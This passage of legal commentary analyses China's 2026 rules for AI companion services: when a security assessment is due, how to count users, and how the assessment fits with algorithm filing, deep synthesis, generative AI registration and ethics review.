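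The main example 董 and 汪 give is how the rules divide users into minors, adults and older people. Age is easy to check, but it is a poor measure of who an AI companion is likely to harm. A healthy 70-year-old gets special protection, whereas a 35-year-old with severe depression is treated as an ordinary adult until a crisis shows in the conversation. Under the Civil Code, whether a person can make binding legal decisions already depends on both age and mental condition. Vietnam's AI law, which they also cite, counts disabled people and people without legal capacity among the vulnerable.

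One proposal would take users' mental condition into account and match each user's risk with the risk of the service. It is modelled on the suitability rule in finance, which requires a firm to check whether an investment suits a customer before selling it. Before a user opened a high-risk function, such as a customised romantic partner or highly immersive role-play, the provider would verify their age, give them a standard questionnaire and a risk notice, and check their behaviour for signs of risk. It would also consider a medical report if the user chose to supply one. If the report and the questionnaire gave different results, the provider would use the more cautious one.

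The test result would determine what the user could do. Low-risk users would get the normal safeguards. People at some risk but with basic judgement would have time limits, fewer functions or stronger warnings. For people at high risk with no one to look after them, the provider could restrict the most immersive functions or, if necessary, turn them off. Because mental health changes, the provider would repeat the test when a user's behaviour changed markedly or a warning went off. Users could challenge the result and ask for a human review, and the provider could not use their answers for advertising profiles or individual pricing.

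This test would reach people whom the age categories miss, and it would give "tiered" a definite meaning. But the provider would have to collect mental health information from everyone who wants a virtual girlfriend, including the many who are well, and the people most attached to the service would have the strongest reason to give false answers. 董 and 汪 recognise the privacy risk and want providers to collect no more than necessary, but a test based on very little information would probably identify few of the people it is meant to find.

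They are less clear about whether the test may keep someone out of a service. They write that the results should not in principle exclude anyone, but their scheme allows a provider to close functions to high-risk users. Another article they propose would require a provider to get a contact person's consent before offering emotional companionship to a user with a mental health problem. They explain that the contact is not meant to restrict access, but an adult whose brother refused consent would be denied that companionship.

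The proposal is also much more detailed about users than about services. Matching users to services requires grading both, but for services 董 and 汪 give only examples of high-risk functions, with no method of ranking them. In finance, a firm can at least measure how much an investment has risen and fallen in the past, but nobody has a comparable record for different kinds of virtual friend. TC260's draft standard might fill this gap, since it grades applications, though not their users.

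### Why the grades may have stayed open

The agencies have not explained why they omitted the levels, but there is a reasonable case for it. Waiting for an agreed scale would have left companion apps without special rules in the meantime. TC260 took almost ten months to go from its call for drafters to a draft standard, whereas the agencies went from draft to final rules in fifteen weeks. A standard is also easier to revise than a rule that five agencies have to reissue together.

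An early scale might also have been wrong. It could easily have ranked risk by realism, with talking robots above video avatars and avatars above plain text, which would have directed regulators towards the robots first. 段 and colleagues doubt that companions become riskier as they become more lifelike. They argue that users often project more feeling onto a companion with no face or body, because the imagination has fewer limits, and that text and voice services remain among the main places where dependence develops.

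Fixed grades also give companies a reason to aim for the lower ones. China Briefing recommends designing products around a target level, which is useful if the company makes the product safer but much less useful if it only changes the product's description.

Leaving the grades open creates problems, though, probably mostly for smaller providers. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, thought that even the draft could bring significant new compliance burdens. The final rules contain no lighter set of duties for a harmless service with few users. Such a service can get lighter treatment only by falling outside Article 2 altogether, so the vague boundary of "continuing emotional interaction" matters far more than it would if the rules had a low tier. This may be one reason large platforms removed user-made characters rather than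 argue about which of them were covered.

The other drawback is local discretion. Under Article 22, a provincial cyberspace office can tell a provider to carry out an assessment even if none of the listed events has occurred, and the article doesn't say on what grounds. An office in one province might treat a small romance app as a serious risk while an office in the next province leaves a similar app alone, and neither would clearly be breaking the rules. Some discretion is useful, because a local official may notice a dangerous service long before it reaches 100,000 users. But a developer deciding how many moderators to hire has no published grade to plan for. Three years after the government promised tiered rules or guidelines for generative AI, the closest thing to a general method is TC260's draft.

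## Recognising when a security assessment is due

Because there are no official risk grades, a provider watches for the events listed in Article 22 of the final rules to know when an assessment is due. The agencies took most of that list from Article 21 of the CAC's draft. The CAC had evidently modelled that article on a 2018 list for services that can influence public opinion.

### The triggers in the draft and the final rules

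Under the CAC's draft, a provider had to carry out an assessment if:

- it put a human-like function online or added related functions;
- new technology or a new application caused a major change in the service;
- the service had at least 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users;
- the service might affect national security, the public interest or the lawful rights of individuals and organisations, or it lacked safeguards;
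- some other situation arose that the CAC had specified.

The agencies kept the launch, change and user-number triggers almost word for word but narrowed the risk trigger. In シティユーワ法律事務所's translation of the final rules, that trigger covers safety risks that may affect national security, the public interest "etc.", and no longer mentions individual rights or missing safeguards.

This matters most when a service harms a single user. 董 and 汪 cite media reports from June 2025 that Zhumengdao (筑梦岛) and similar chat apps had serious safety flaws and had led a ten-year-old girl to cut her wrist. Under the draft, a provider that learned of such a case would clearly have had to assess its service, because the danger to the girl was enough. Under the final rules, the duty depends on whether the public interest is at stake. It probably is if the victim is a child and the same flaw could hurt other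 children. This is less certain for one adult who loses savings to a manipulative character. A regulator could use the "etc." to include that adult, but a provider can't tell from it whether an assessment is due.

Article 22 also contains a new duty, in a separate paragraph, to carry out an assessment when a cyberspace office at provincial level or above gives notice. This probably makes up for much of what the agencies cut from the risk trigger, because a provider without proper safeguards is a poor judge of whether it has them and has little reason to report itself. The paragraph does not require written notice or set a minimum time for completing the assessment.

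The last item on the draft's list let only the CAC specify other situations. The final rules add "relevant departments", so the police or the MIIT may have a say in future additions.

### Why small services are not exempt

Launching a service triggers a security assessment regardless of user numbers, so even a companion app that expects 800 users needs one when it starts. If the app later reaches a user threshold, it needs another. 贾 and 龙 noted that the draft contained no exemption from the assessment, and the agencies did not add one to the final rules.

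Readers who skip to the advice at the end of the alert Latham & Watkins published on 8 July 2026 will wrongly conclude that small apps are exempt. The alert lists the triggers correctly, starting with the launch of a service, but the advice tells only providers that meet the user thresholds to begin preparing reports. This makes more sense for companies whose services launched before the rules took effect, because their user numbers were the most likely reason they would owe a report a week later.

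A general exemption would also have fitted badly with the app stores' check, since Article 25 makes no exception for small apps.

### The 2018 list

The older list comes from the rules on security assessment of services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", which took effect on 30 November 2018. DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018) contains a full English translation, and China Justice Observer's *Regulations on the Security Assessment of Internet-based information services* (2018) lists the rules as valid.

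China Media Project describes the targets of the 2018 rules as services that could affect the news cycle, set the public agenda or support collective action. Article 2 names forums, microblogs, chat rooms, short videos and live streaming, among others. In most of these, people address one another, whereas an AI companion usually talks to one user in private. The CAC nevertheless reused the structure of those rules for companion services.

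| Event | 2018 rules | Draft, Article 21 | Final rules, Article 22 | Deadline in the 2018 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | A public-opinion service goes online or adds such functions | A human-like function goes online, or the provider adds related functions | The provider launches a human-like service or adds related functions | Before launch |
| Change | New technology causes a major change in the service's influence on opinion or capacity to mobilise people | New technology causes a major change in the service | The same | Before the new technology or function goes online |
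| Growth | A marked rise in users causes a major change in that influence or capacity | 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly active users | The same | 30 working days after the event |
| Risk | Illegal or harmful information has spread, and existing safeguards can hardly control it | Possible harm to national security, the public interest or individual rights, or missing safeguards | Safety risks that may affect national security, the public interest "etc." | 30 working days after the event |
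| Notice | Written notice from a cyberspace office or the police, at city level or above | None | Notice from a cyberspace office at provincial level or above | 30 working days after the event |
| Other cases | None | Set by the CAC | Set by the CAC and relevant departments | None |

The agencies' new paragraph restores the 2018 notice trigger, which the CAC had left out of its draft. The agencies moved the power to issue notices from the city to the province and did not give it to the police. A companion provider is therefore less likely to get demands from several local offices at once, though its provincial office can still act on information from the police.

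Fixed numbers are an easier test of growth than a "marked" rise, but they don't capture growth past the last threshold. Under the 2018 rules, continued growth can require repeated assessments if it changes how the service can affect public opinion. Under Article 22, a companion service that has passed both thresholds can grow from 1 million registered users to 50 million without reaching another. Dependence would be a much larger problem at that size, but the provincial office would have to use its power of notice if it wanted a new assessment.

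The risk trigger that regulators set in 2018 applied once harmful information had spread. The one in Article 22 applies once a risk exists, and because that risk may build up slowly as users become more attached to the service, a provider will often struggle to name the day it began.

### Whether the 2018 deadlines apply

Article 22 gives no deadline for any of its triggers. Whether a provider can use the deadlines in the 2018 rules depends partly on a phrase in the draft, which required providers to carry out the assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions" (按照国家有关规定).

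Chinese regulators often use this phrase to bring in other rules without naming them. 解 and 赵 (2023), in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, quote the same words from Article 17 of the generative AI rules, which deals with security assessments of public-opinion services. The 2018 rules cover that kind of service, so they are the obvious ones for Article 17 to refer to. In the draft, the phrase could have brought in the 2018 rules' deadlines as well, or it could have referred to more specific rules that the CAC had yet to write.

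シティユーワ法律事務所's translation has no such phrase in Article 22. The agencies probably removed it deliberately, because the translation includes it in Articles 11 (cleaning training data), 14 (measures for minors) and 17 (audits of minors' data). 段 and colleagues' Chinese summary of the assessment duty also omits it. A summary is weak evidence of exact wording, so a provider that wants to rely on the omission should check the Chinese text of Article 22 in the official order.

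If the phrase is gone, the 2018 deadlines probably do not apply through Article 22. The reporting channels also differ, because the 2018 rules have providers report through a national online platform to the cyberspace office and the police, at city level or above, while Article 22 sends the report to the provincial cyberspace office. Applying only the deadlines from the 2018 rules would need some basis in the text, and the phrase was the best one available.

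The 2018 rules can still apply separately. A companion app where users publish characters, comment on them and share conversations resembles a forum, so its provider may need an assessment under both sets of rules. The provider of an app that offers only private conversations has a better argument that the 2018 rules don't cover the app, although their definition also includes any other service that can incite the public to take specific action.

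There are other reasons to finish the report before a launch. Latham & Watkins read the launch trigger as requiring the assessment before the service starts. Article 10 requires providers to put safety measures into operation together with the functions they protect, which is hard to do without examining those measures first. A store may also refuse to list an app that has no assessment. Stores can act quickly and on a large scale. 解 and 赵 give the example of a leading app store operator that removed almost 100 ChatGPT-related apps on 31 July 2023. The generative AI rules would not take effect for another two weeks, and the operator cited licensing requirements under the earlier deep synthesis rules.

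One requirement in Article 23 supports the opposite view, that the report can follow the launch. The provider must assess how many users it has, how long they use the service and how it handles their complaints, and a service that has not opened has no such data. The agencies may have written that list mainly for running services, or they may accept estimates in a first report. Estimates seem more likely, since the store's check would make little sense if an app could always promise to submit its assessment later.

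When growth or an incident triggers an assessment, the 2018 limit of 30 working days (six weeks, or longer with public holidays) is a reasonable target, but meeting it does not guarantee compliance. When the provincial office demands an assessment, the provider should meet the deadline in the notice.

### New functions and major changes

贾 and 龙 found it fairly easy to tell whether a provider had launched or added a function, but thought "major change" was open to interpretation. The 2018 rules give some guidance on that term by covering changes to a service's functions, technical methods or basic resources that significantly alter its influence on public opinion. By analogy, a change to an AI companion would be major if it significantly altered the dangers that the human-like service rules address, such as dependence or poor handling of a crisis.

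Replacing a language model with one that remembers two years of conversation instead of two weeks is probably a major change, because users may become far more attached even though the screen looks the same. Switching to a model that answers half a second faster probably isn't. A change may also come from a supplier, which can update the model behind an API overnight and make a reserved character affectionate. The company running the app probably still has to assess the result, so it needs its supplier to announce updates in advance.

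The change trigger applies only if new technology or a new application causes the change. A company can turn a virtual friend into a virtual lover by rewriting a page of instructions, with no new technology. It would then have to consider whether it had added a related function. It should usually conclude that it had, because romantic role-play offers the user something different.

It makes more sense to assess the tool users build characters with than to treat every new character as a new function, because a platform with millions of user-made characters could never assess them one at a time. In 崔's article, Huang Wenhong of the China Center for Information Industry Development expects platforms to strengthen their own review and safety testing when users create and publish characters. That would be routine moderation, and the provider would describe the process in its assessment. But if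 the platform starts to allow a kind of character it previously blocked, such as dead relatives, it has a much weaker case for relying on the old assessment.

### Counting users

Neither text defines a user, so the two thresholds are less exact than they look. Mayer Brown translate the figures as "one million or more" and "100,000 or more". This is the normal meaning of the Chinese word 以上, which in the Civil Code includes the number itself. A service with exactly 100,000 monthly active users has therefore reached the threshold.

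Most services will reach the threshold of 100,000 monthly active users before the threshold of 1 million registered users. A service will reach the registered-user threshold first only if fewer than one in ten of its registered users are active in a given month, so that threshold will mainly affect older apps with many abandoned accounts.

A provider counting its registered users has to decide whether to subtract deleted accounts and whether to count a person with two accounts once or twice. Identity checks make duplicate accounts easier to recognise. 钟 tried several apps under the new rules and found that EVE and MoMood required adults to enter their name, identity card number and an emergency contact's telephone number. But a provider may also have thousands of old accounts whose owners never completed the check, and the rules do not specify whether these still count as registered users.

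A provider can count monthly users over a calendar month or any 30-day period, and it can include everyone who opened the app or only those who sent a message. This choice is harder for companion apps because many characters message users first. A user who reads a character's good-morning message every day but never replies could easily be among the most attached. Counting everyone who opened the app would include that user and bring the assessment forward by a few weeks at most. The provider should write down its method before it gets near the 100,000-user threshold, since a definition adopted at 99,000 will look like an attempt to stay below it.

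Users are also harder to count when a companion is part of a large general app. Article 22 concerns providers of human-like interactive services, so the natural reading is that only the companion's users count. The provider can measure how many people open a companion chat in a month, but it cannot count the companion's registered users in the same way because people register only for the app as a whole.

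Suppose a general app with 5 million registered users adds a companion that 40,000 people use each month. The app is above both thresholds on the first day if all its users count, but below the monthly one if only the companion's users count. This makes little difference at first, because adding the companion already requires an assessment and the provider can give both totals in the same report. When the companion reaches 100,000 monthly users, however, a provider that counts only those users has to assess the service again, whereas one that counts everybody may believe that its first report already covered the thresholds. The broader count can therefore lead to fewer reports, which is a good reason not to rely on it.

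A separate companion app such as ByteDance's Maoxiang avoids most of this, because everyone who registers there is clearly a user of the companion service. Splitting a companion into several smaller apps to stay below the thresholds would help little, since each launch would need its own assessment.

### A worked example

Suppose a company in Chengdu launches a text companion for adults in the autumn of 2026. The launch requires an assessment, and the report goes to the cyberspace office of Sichuan province. Article 22 does not set a date for sending the report, but the company should send it before opening the app to the public. The company has no users yet, so it gives estimates and explains how it made them.

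By month 4 the app has 300,000 registered users and 100,000 monthly active users. Registrations are far below 1 million, but a service needs to reach only one of the two thresholds, so the company must do a second assessment. That conclusion depends on how it counts active users. If 15,000 of them opened the app without sending a message, a stricter method that excludes them gives 85,000 and postpones the duty. The company also has to decide when any deadline starts, which could be the day the 100,000th user of the month appeared or the day it completed the month's figures. If it uses the 2018 limit as a guide, it has about six weeks from either date.

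In month 7 the company adds voice cloning, which lets a character speak in the voice from a recording the user uploads. This is an added function, so the launch trigger applies again even though the app is not new. It is probably also a major change through new technology, because hearing a former partner's voice every evening may affect a user far more than reading text. One assessment before release can cover both, so the company does not have to decide which description is correct. 解, 任 and 周 list voice generation among the technologies under the deep synthesis rules, so the company also has to check its duties under those rules, including its algorithm filing.

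A former partner whose voice is cloned may never have agreed to the copying. Under the draft, possible harm to that person's rights would have been a separate reason for an assessment. The agencies removed that reason from the final rules, so such harm counts only if the risk also affects the public interest or something comparable, for example because fraudsters could use the function on a large scale.

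In month 12 the app reaches 1 million registered users, and it is unclear whether the company owes a fourth report. The two user thresholds appear in one item, joined by "or". Read literally, the item describes a single situation, which the service entered in month 4 and has not left, so nothing new has happened. Latham & Watkins' wording, "upon reaching" either number, suggests two separate events. The rule's purpose gives some support to this second reading because registered users have more than tripled since month 4, but growth from 300,000 to 999,999 would not have required a report.

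The literal reading is slightly better, but it has an odd consequence. If the app had dropped to 90,000 monthly active users in month 5 and recovered to 105,000 in month 6, it would have left the situation and entered it again. It would then have to file another report, while an app that grew steadily to 1 million registered users would not. Regulators are unlikely to want that result. In practice, the company could ask the provincial office or send an updated report. Much of the assessment from month 7 should still be usable, so an update would take less work than disputing the meaning of "or".

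### Services already running on 15 July 2026

The rules have no transitional article, so existing providers had to work out their obligations for themselves. For large services these are fairly clear, because the user-number trigger covers any service with enough users, even if it reached that number before the rules took effect. A companion app with 2 million registered users on 15 July, the day they took effect, was therefore required to do an assessment from that day. In April, 段 and colleagues had advised companies to complete their compliance work for human-like services before 15 July.

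It is harder to tell whether an assessment is due for small services that launched before the rules applied. Suppose a companion service launched in 2025, had 20,000 monthly active users on 15 July 2026, which was below both thresholds, and had not changed. Its provider can fairly argue that it owed no assessment yet, because under the Legislation Law departmental rules do not apply retroactively, except for special provisions that better protect people's rights. This argument works only for these older services, and perhaps only for a time, because small services are not exempt in general.

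A regulator could answer that the provider continued to offer the service after 15 July, and that the agencies surely did not mean to leave all small, older companion services unassessed. This is a sensible policy argument, but it does not fit the wording of the trigger, which refers to launching a service or adding functions.

A provider that keeps developing its app is unlikely to stay exempt for long, because adding another human-like function will require an assessment. Even complying with the new rules might trigger one, since many older apps had to add a minors' mode or age checks. A strict official could argue that these are "related functions", although it would be perverse to require more paperwork because of a safety feature. App stores may also ask for an assessment from an app that has been listed for years, because their duties under Article 25 include routine management as well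 as the check before listing.

The provincial office can also require an assessment by sending a notice. Under the older rules, at least one local authority already assesses more than new launches. *互联网新技术新应用安全评估专项*, a Shanghai government tender, seeks a contractor to carry out at least 28 assessments. These cover launches and major changes of services with social mobilisation capacity, as well as functions that high-priority companies already have online. The tender does not specifically concern human-like services, but it suggests that Shanghai's regulators could examine them even if they had been online for some time.

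Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao avoided the question of whether a security assessment was due by withdrawing their user-made characters. Xinhua called this a suspension, so the characters may return. If they return and offer continuing emotional interaction, the platforms will be adding a human-like function under rules already in force and will have to assess it first.

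## Fitting the assessment together with earlier AI filings

A companion app that needs an assessment under Article 22 usually has to make other filings too, because a chatbot that plays a character is also an algorithm service, a deep synthesis service and a generative AI service. The procedures are easy to confuse because Chinese officials use the same term, 备案 (giving an authority information for its records), both for entering an algorithm in the CAC's register and for getting a generative AI service onto a separate public list.

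### Algorithm filing since 2022

The oldest of these duties comes from *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), the rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect on 1 March 2022. The CAC wrote the draft alone, and three other agencies joined it for the final version. Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), in *Translation*, put this first among the changes between the draft and the final version.

Article 2 defines recommendation technology broadly enough to include companion chatbots, even though they don't recommend anything in the ordinary sense. The definition covers algorithms that generate or synthesise content, as well as personalised feeds, rankings, search filters and automated dispatching. The language model that writes a character's replies is covered because it generates content. If the app also chooses which characters to show each user on its home page, that is a personalised feed, so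 the provider may have two algorithms to file.

Article 24 requires a filing only from public-opinion services, as the 2018 assessment rules define them. The provider files through the CAC's online system within ten working days of starting the service. The filing includes the provider's name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report on the algorithm and the text the provider proposes to publish. *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide on the Guangzhou city government's website, adds a signed undertaking and a description of how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm safety.

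The provider has 10 working days to update its filing when the filed information changes, and 20 working days to cancel it when the service ends. The cyberspace authorities have 30 working days to accept a complete file and issue a number, or to refuse an incomplete one and give reasons. Once it has a number, the provider must show it prominently in its app, with a link to the published information, which briefly explains how the algorithm works and what it is for. The self-assessment report, which would tell users much more about the risks, goes only to the regulator.

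*算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* (刘, 2025) describes scholarly disputes over the legal character of such a filing, unclear limits on what companies must submit, and the lack of a proper system for making the information public. 刘 would treat the filing as a factual act, which in administrative law means roughly that the authority records something without granting a right. That fits the ordinary meaning of 备案 but fits practice less well, because an app store may reject an app without a filing number, and for a small developer the number then works much like a licence.

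### The deep synthesis rules

In November 2022 the CAC, the MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security issued *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), which took effect on 10 January 2023. Deep synthesis is their term for using deep learning, virtual reality and similar techniques to produce text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. Article 23 includes question-and-answer dialogue, so even a companion that only exchanges text messages is a deep synthesis service.

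Under Article 19, a provider whose deep synthesis service is a public-opinion service must file its algorithm under the 2022 rules. This filing uses the same register, forms and deadlines, so a company that has already filed its dialogue algorithm should not need a second entry for it. When a companion app calls another company's model, the model company files as a technical supporter and the app company files as the provider. Both must show their filing numbers and link to the published information.

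The deep synthesis rules contain two separate duties to assess safety. Article 20 requires an assessment when a provider launches a new product, application or function with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity. Article 15 requires one from companies that offer tools for generating or editing faces, voices and other biometric information, whether or not they meet that condition. These companies can do the assessment themselves or hire a specialised institution. A companion app that clones voices comes under Article 15 even if every conversation on it is private.

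Article 14 gives some protection to the person whose voice is in the recording by requiring the provider to prompt the user to inform that person and get their separate consent. For a former partner whose voice a user uploads, this older article may be more useful than the assessment under Article 22. The protection is still weak, because the provider only has to prompt the user, and someone who wants to hear a former partner's voice has an obvious reason to click "yes" without asking them.

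### Registration of generative AI services

Article 17 of the 2023 generative AI rules requires a provider of a public-opinion service to carry out a security assessment and complete algorithm filing under the 2022 rules. 解 and 赵 treat this article as the core regulatory requirement for generative AI services. It does not mention registering a model or a service. That procedure grew out of the way the CAC applied the article, and it now takes more work than algorithm filing.

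Generative AI registration has a full form (备案) and a lighter, local form (登记). English-language sources often call them "filing" and "registration", which makes them easy to confuse with algorithm filing. For full registration, the provider applies to its provincial cyberspace office, and the application then goes to the CAC. The application normally contains a safety assessment based on the national standard for generative AI, the user agreement, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a bank of test questions. The CAC publishes the names and numbers of the services that pass, but not their assessments.

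Applicants should allow time for filing. At a Beijing government press conference in February 2026, officials said filing in the city took two months on average, after it had introduced one-to-one guidance for applicants, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Some companies wait longer than the average, and Beijing probably has more practice than most provinces, since it had 216 registered models, the most in the country.

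The lighter route is for an application that directly calls a fully registered model, through an API or otherwise. The local cyberspace office registers the application, and the model does not go through the CAC's procedure again. According to the Guangzhou guide, this route also covers only public-opinion services offered to the public in China. The word "directly" may matter when a developer retrains the model. A developer that only sends the supplier's model instructions for a character is clearly calling it directly. If the developer first retrains the model on thousands of romantic conversations, the model that answers users is no longer quite the registered one, and the local office could reasonably ask for full registration.

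The latest official count is in 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice the CAC published on 20 November. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed full registration and 955 applications or functions had completed local registration. The table's earlier figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) for the end of 2025, 第一财经's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) for June, and 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) for August.

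| Date | Full registrations | Local registrations |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Full registration has grown steadily, by 120 to 133 services in each of the last three two-month periods. Local registration has sped up, with 68 new applications in May and June, 133 in July and August, and 224 in September and October. The human-like service rules took effect in the middle of that period, and app stores' checks may have pushed some companion apps to register. But the CAC doesn't sort local registrations by type of service, and rapid growth in all kinds of apps built on other companies' models would produce the same figures.

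The CAC counted one human-like interactive service among the 133 full registrations in September and October. This is fairly good evidence that the new rules have not replaced generative AI registration for companion apps. It is much weaker evidence of how many companion apps there are, because most small ones probably call someone else's model and use the local route.

The CAC also requires an application that is already online to display the name and number of the registered service it uses, either in a prominent place or on its product page. A user of a companion app can therefore find out whose model generates the replies. The human-like service rules do not similarly require publication of the security assessment, although its findings about dependence or crises would probably matter more to that user.

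### What the draft borrowed

The CAC's 2025 draft took most of its oversight measures from earlier rules, including the provider's own assessment, the algorithm filing and the check by app stores. Article 25 of the final human-like service rules, which covers app stores, nearly copies Article 13 of the deep synthesis rules. It repeats Article 13's requirement that stores check an app's "security assessment, filing and so on", as well as its list of responses to a violation. 段 and colleagues see this as continuing the approach, begun with the deep synthesis rules, of placing duties on both the source of a service and the platform that distributes it.

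The important change is that Article 22 requires a service that offers continuing emotional interaction to assess itself when it launches, whether or not it could influence the public. Under Article 17 of the generative AI rules and Article 20 of the deep synthesis rules, a provider could at least argue that a private chat between one person and one character has no effect on public opinion and so needs no assessment. The change makes sense given the harms the regulator had in mind, since a character can encourage a lonely person to stop seeing friends without mobilising anyone.

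No article in the human-like service rules lets a provider submit an earlier assessment in place of the new one, and the rules do not mention generative AI registration. App stores may still ask for that registration, because the phrase "and so on" allows for other filings and the generative AI rules also apply to the app.

### Whether every companion provider has to file its algorithm

The agencies dropped the public-opinion condition for assessments, but it is less clear whether they dropped it for algorithm filing. Article 26 of the final rules (Article 25 in the draft) requires providers of human-like interactive services to file their algorithms, and to update and cancel those filings, under the 2022 rules. It does not mention public opinion, but the 2022 rules require a filing only from public-opinion services. Article 26 either creates a filing duty for every provider and takes only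 the procedure from the 2022 rules, or it refers to the existing duty, which many private companion services never had.

Comparison with the earlier texts favours a filing duty for all providers. In the deep synthesis and generative AI rules, the drafters wrote the condition into the filing article even though that article also referred to the 2022 rules, so they evidently did not rely on the reference alone to bring the condition in. Article 26 has the reference but not the condition, and the natural explanation is that the agencies meant to leave the condition out. Article 25 also supports this reading, because it requires app stores to check the filing of apps that provide human-like services and makes no exception for apps that don't need to file.

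Article 26 seems more likely to create a duty for every provider than to confirm an existing one, though there is a decent argument for the second reading. The deep synthesis rules use 参照 ("by reference to") for filings by technical supporters, a term Chinese lawyers use to extend a rule to people it doesn't directly cover. For providers already under the 2022 rules, they use 按照 ("in accordance with"). シティユーワ法律事務所's translation of Article 26 has に従って, which corresponds to "in accordance with". If the agencies chose their words as carefully in 2026, they were confirming an existing duty. This is weak evidence, because drafters often copy a standard formula without thinking about its history.

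In practice the dispute rarely matters, because regulators and lawyers read the condition very broadly. 王 and 杨 of the law firm Guantao advise in *企业如何正确认识算法备案?* that any company providing information services to the public may count as a public-opinion service. The main text of the Guangzhou guide goes further and requires a filing from every company that uses recommendation algorithms to provide internet information services in China, though a comment in its margin quotes Article 24 with the condition included. The provider of a private companion could win the argument about Article 26 and still find that its local office expects a filing.

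The 2022 rules let a provider file up to ten working days after it starts the service, and the authorities then have 30 working days to respond. But an app store has to check the filing before it lists the app. If the store requires a filing number, the provider must file and receive the number before it can launch there. The ten working days therefore help mainly services that people reach through a website.

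### Ethics review

The 2026 measures on AI ethics review, which mainly concern research and development, apply to companies as well as universities, research institutes and medical institutions. 解, 任 and 周 date them to March 2026, while 段 and colleagues say they were issued and took effect on 2 April.

An organisation first reviews its own project, normally through an ethics committee whose members cover technology, ethics and law. The committee looks at human wellbeing, fairness, control, transparency, responsibility and privacy. For emotional AI, 段 and colleagues expect wellbeing and control to matter most, especially whether the algorithm could damage users' mental health or manipulate them in ways the developer can't stop. A small company without a committee can use a service centre that local or sector authorities set up.

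The list of projects that also need expert review includes "human-machine fusion systems" (人机融合系统), which may cover companion robots. Text apps are less clearly covered, since "fusion" suggests a closer connection between person and machine than typing on a phone. The list also includes algorithms, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion and guide social consciousness, which would fit a famous virtual presenter better than a private companion.

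The measures waive the expert review if the activity already goes through registration, filing or administrative approval and the authority makes ethics a condition of approval. For example, 段 and colleagues write that a company that has completed its assessment and algorithm filing under the human-like service rules may skip the expert review if the filing procedure includes ethics among its conditions. 解, 任 and 周 describe the waiver similarly for filings under the algorithm, deep synthesis and generative AI rules.

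It is hard to show from the text alone that this condition is met. Article 9 of the human-like service rules requires providers to have a system for ethics review, but Article 23 does not list ethics among the subjects of the assessment, and Article 26 sets no ethical condition for algorithm filing. An official could reply that the filing documents describe the company's internal safety systems, including ethics review, but confirming that a company has an ethics committee is different from deciding that its product is ethically acceptable. And if 刘 is right that a filing only records information, it has no conditions of approval, so ethics cannot be one of them. A company that wants to use the waiver should get confirmation from the authority in charge of the expert review. Even with the waiver, the company would still have to carry out its own internal review.

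### The draft on virtual humans

In April 2026 the CAC published draft rules on digital virtual humans, meaning computer-generated figures such as virtual presenters, AI actors and virtual idols, and took comments until 6 May. According to 段 and colleagues, the human-like service rules deal with how an algorithm behaves towards a person, while the virtual human draft deals with whose identity the algorithm appears under and whether users will take it for a particular individual.

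A companion with an animated face could fall under both the human-like service rules and the draft on digital humans. The draft would require a prominent label containing the words 数字人 ("digital human") for as long as the figure is on screen. A company that builds a figure from someone's sensitive personal information would need that person's separate consent, and would have to delete the figure if the person withdrew consent. The draft also protects well-known pen names, stage names and online names, and covers the use of a dead person's likeness. The provision on likeness matters for apps that recreate dead relatives, because the human-like service rules regulate the user's relationship with the copy but contain little about the rights of the person copied.

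The virtual human draft links to the existing algorithm filing and security assessment instead of setting up a new register. A company that adds an animated figure to its companion would therefore mostly have to expand documents it already has. A text-only companion would have no obligations under the draft. Providers should check for a final version before relying on these details.

### The complaint of duplication

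A small companion provider may have to describe its safeguards in an algorithm self-assessment, a generative AI registration, the Article 22 assessment and perhaps an ethics review. Full registration and the Article 22 assessment both cover training data. Apart from the ethics waiver, completing one procedure does not exempt the provider from another. A company with a legal department can handle the extra work fairly easily, but a five-person team could lose weeks it would otherwise spend making the product safer.

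The best argument for a separate assessment is that the older procedures cover something else. 陈姿含, in a November 2026 column for 法治日报, describes Chinese AI regulation as moving from data, algorithms and networks to content, and now to the relationship between a person and a machine. Content rules apply to finished outputs, which a company can block, delete or label. 陈 argues that many individually lawful messages can add up to emotional manipulation, so regulators must also examine the product's design and purpose. For example, if a character told a user every night that nobody else understands them, a keyword filter would not flag any of the messages.

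The same point applies to apps built on a registered model. The supplier's tests may show that the model refuses to explain how to make a bomb, but they can't show what happens when an app developer tells it to play a jealous boyfriend, because the developer added that role after the tests.

The rules overlap more than 陈's three stages imply. The 2022 algorithm rules already forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction, and the generative AI rules already require measures against excessive dependence among minors. Conversely, Articles 8 and 11 of the human-like service rules contain long lists of banned content and duties about training data. This overlap gives the complaint about repeated paperwork some force, even if the separate assessment is justified.

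*生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索*, a study of algorithm filing for generative AI, recommends that agencies share filing information with one another. It also finds that the authorities do not fully carry out their duties in the filing process and that the supervisory rules need improvement. In 郭's report, the standards official Fan Kefeng also wanted better coordination between departments. Sharing would help with ethics review, which involves other ministries. But algorithm filing, generative AI registration and the Article 22 assessment all go to the CAC or its local offices, so most of the repetition is within one system. The CAC could remove much of it by accepting one description of the company, its model and its data for all three procedures, with a separate part for each. Providers would still have to answer the new questions about dependence and crises, and officials would have less repeated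 text to read.

### One app and its filings

Suppose a company in Hangzhou plans a companion app for adults. The app calls a large company's fully registered model through an API, and the Hangzhou company does not train or fine-tune any model. Users chat privately with characters, by text or with one of six ready-made synthetic voices, and each character has a still portrait.

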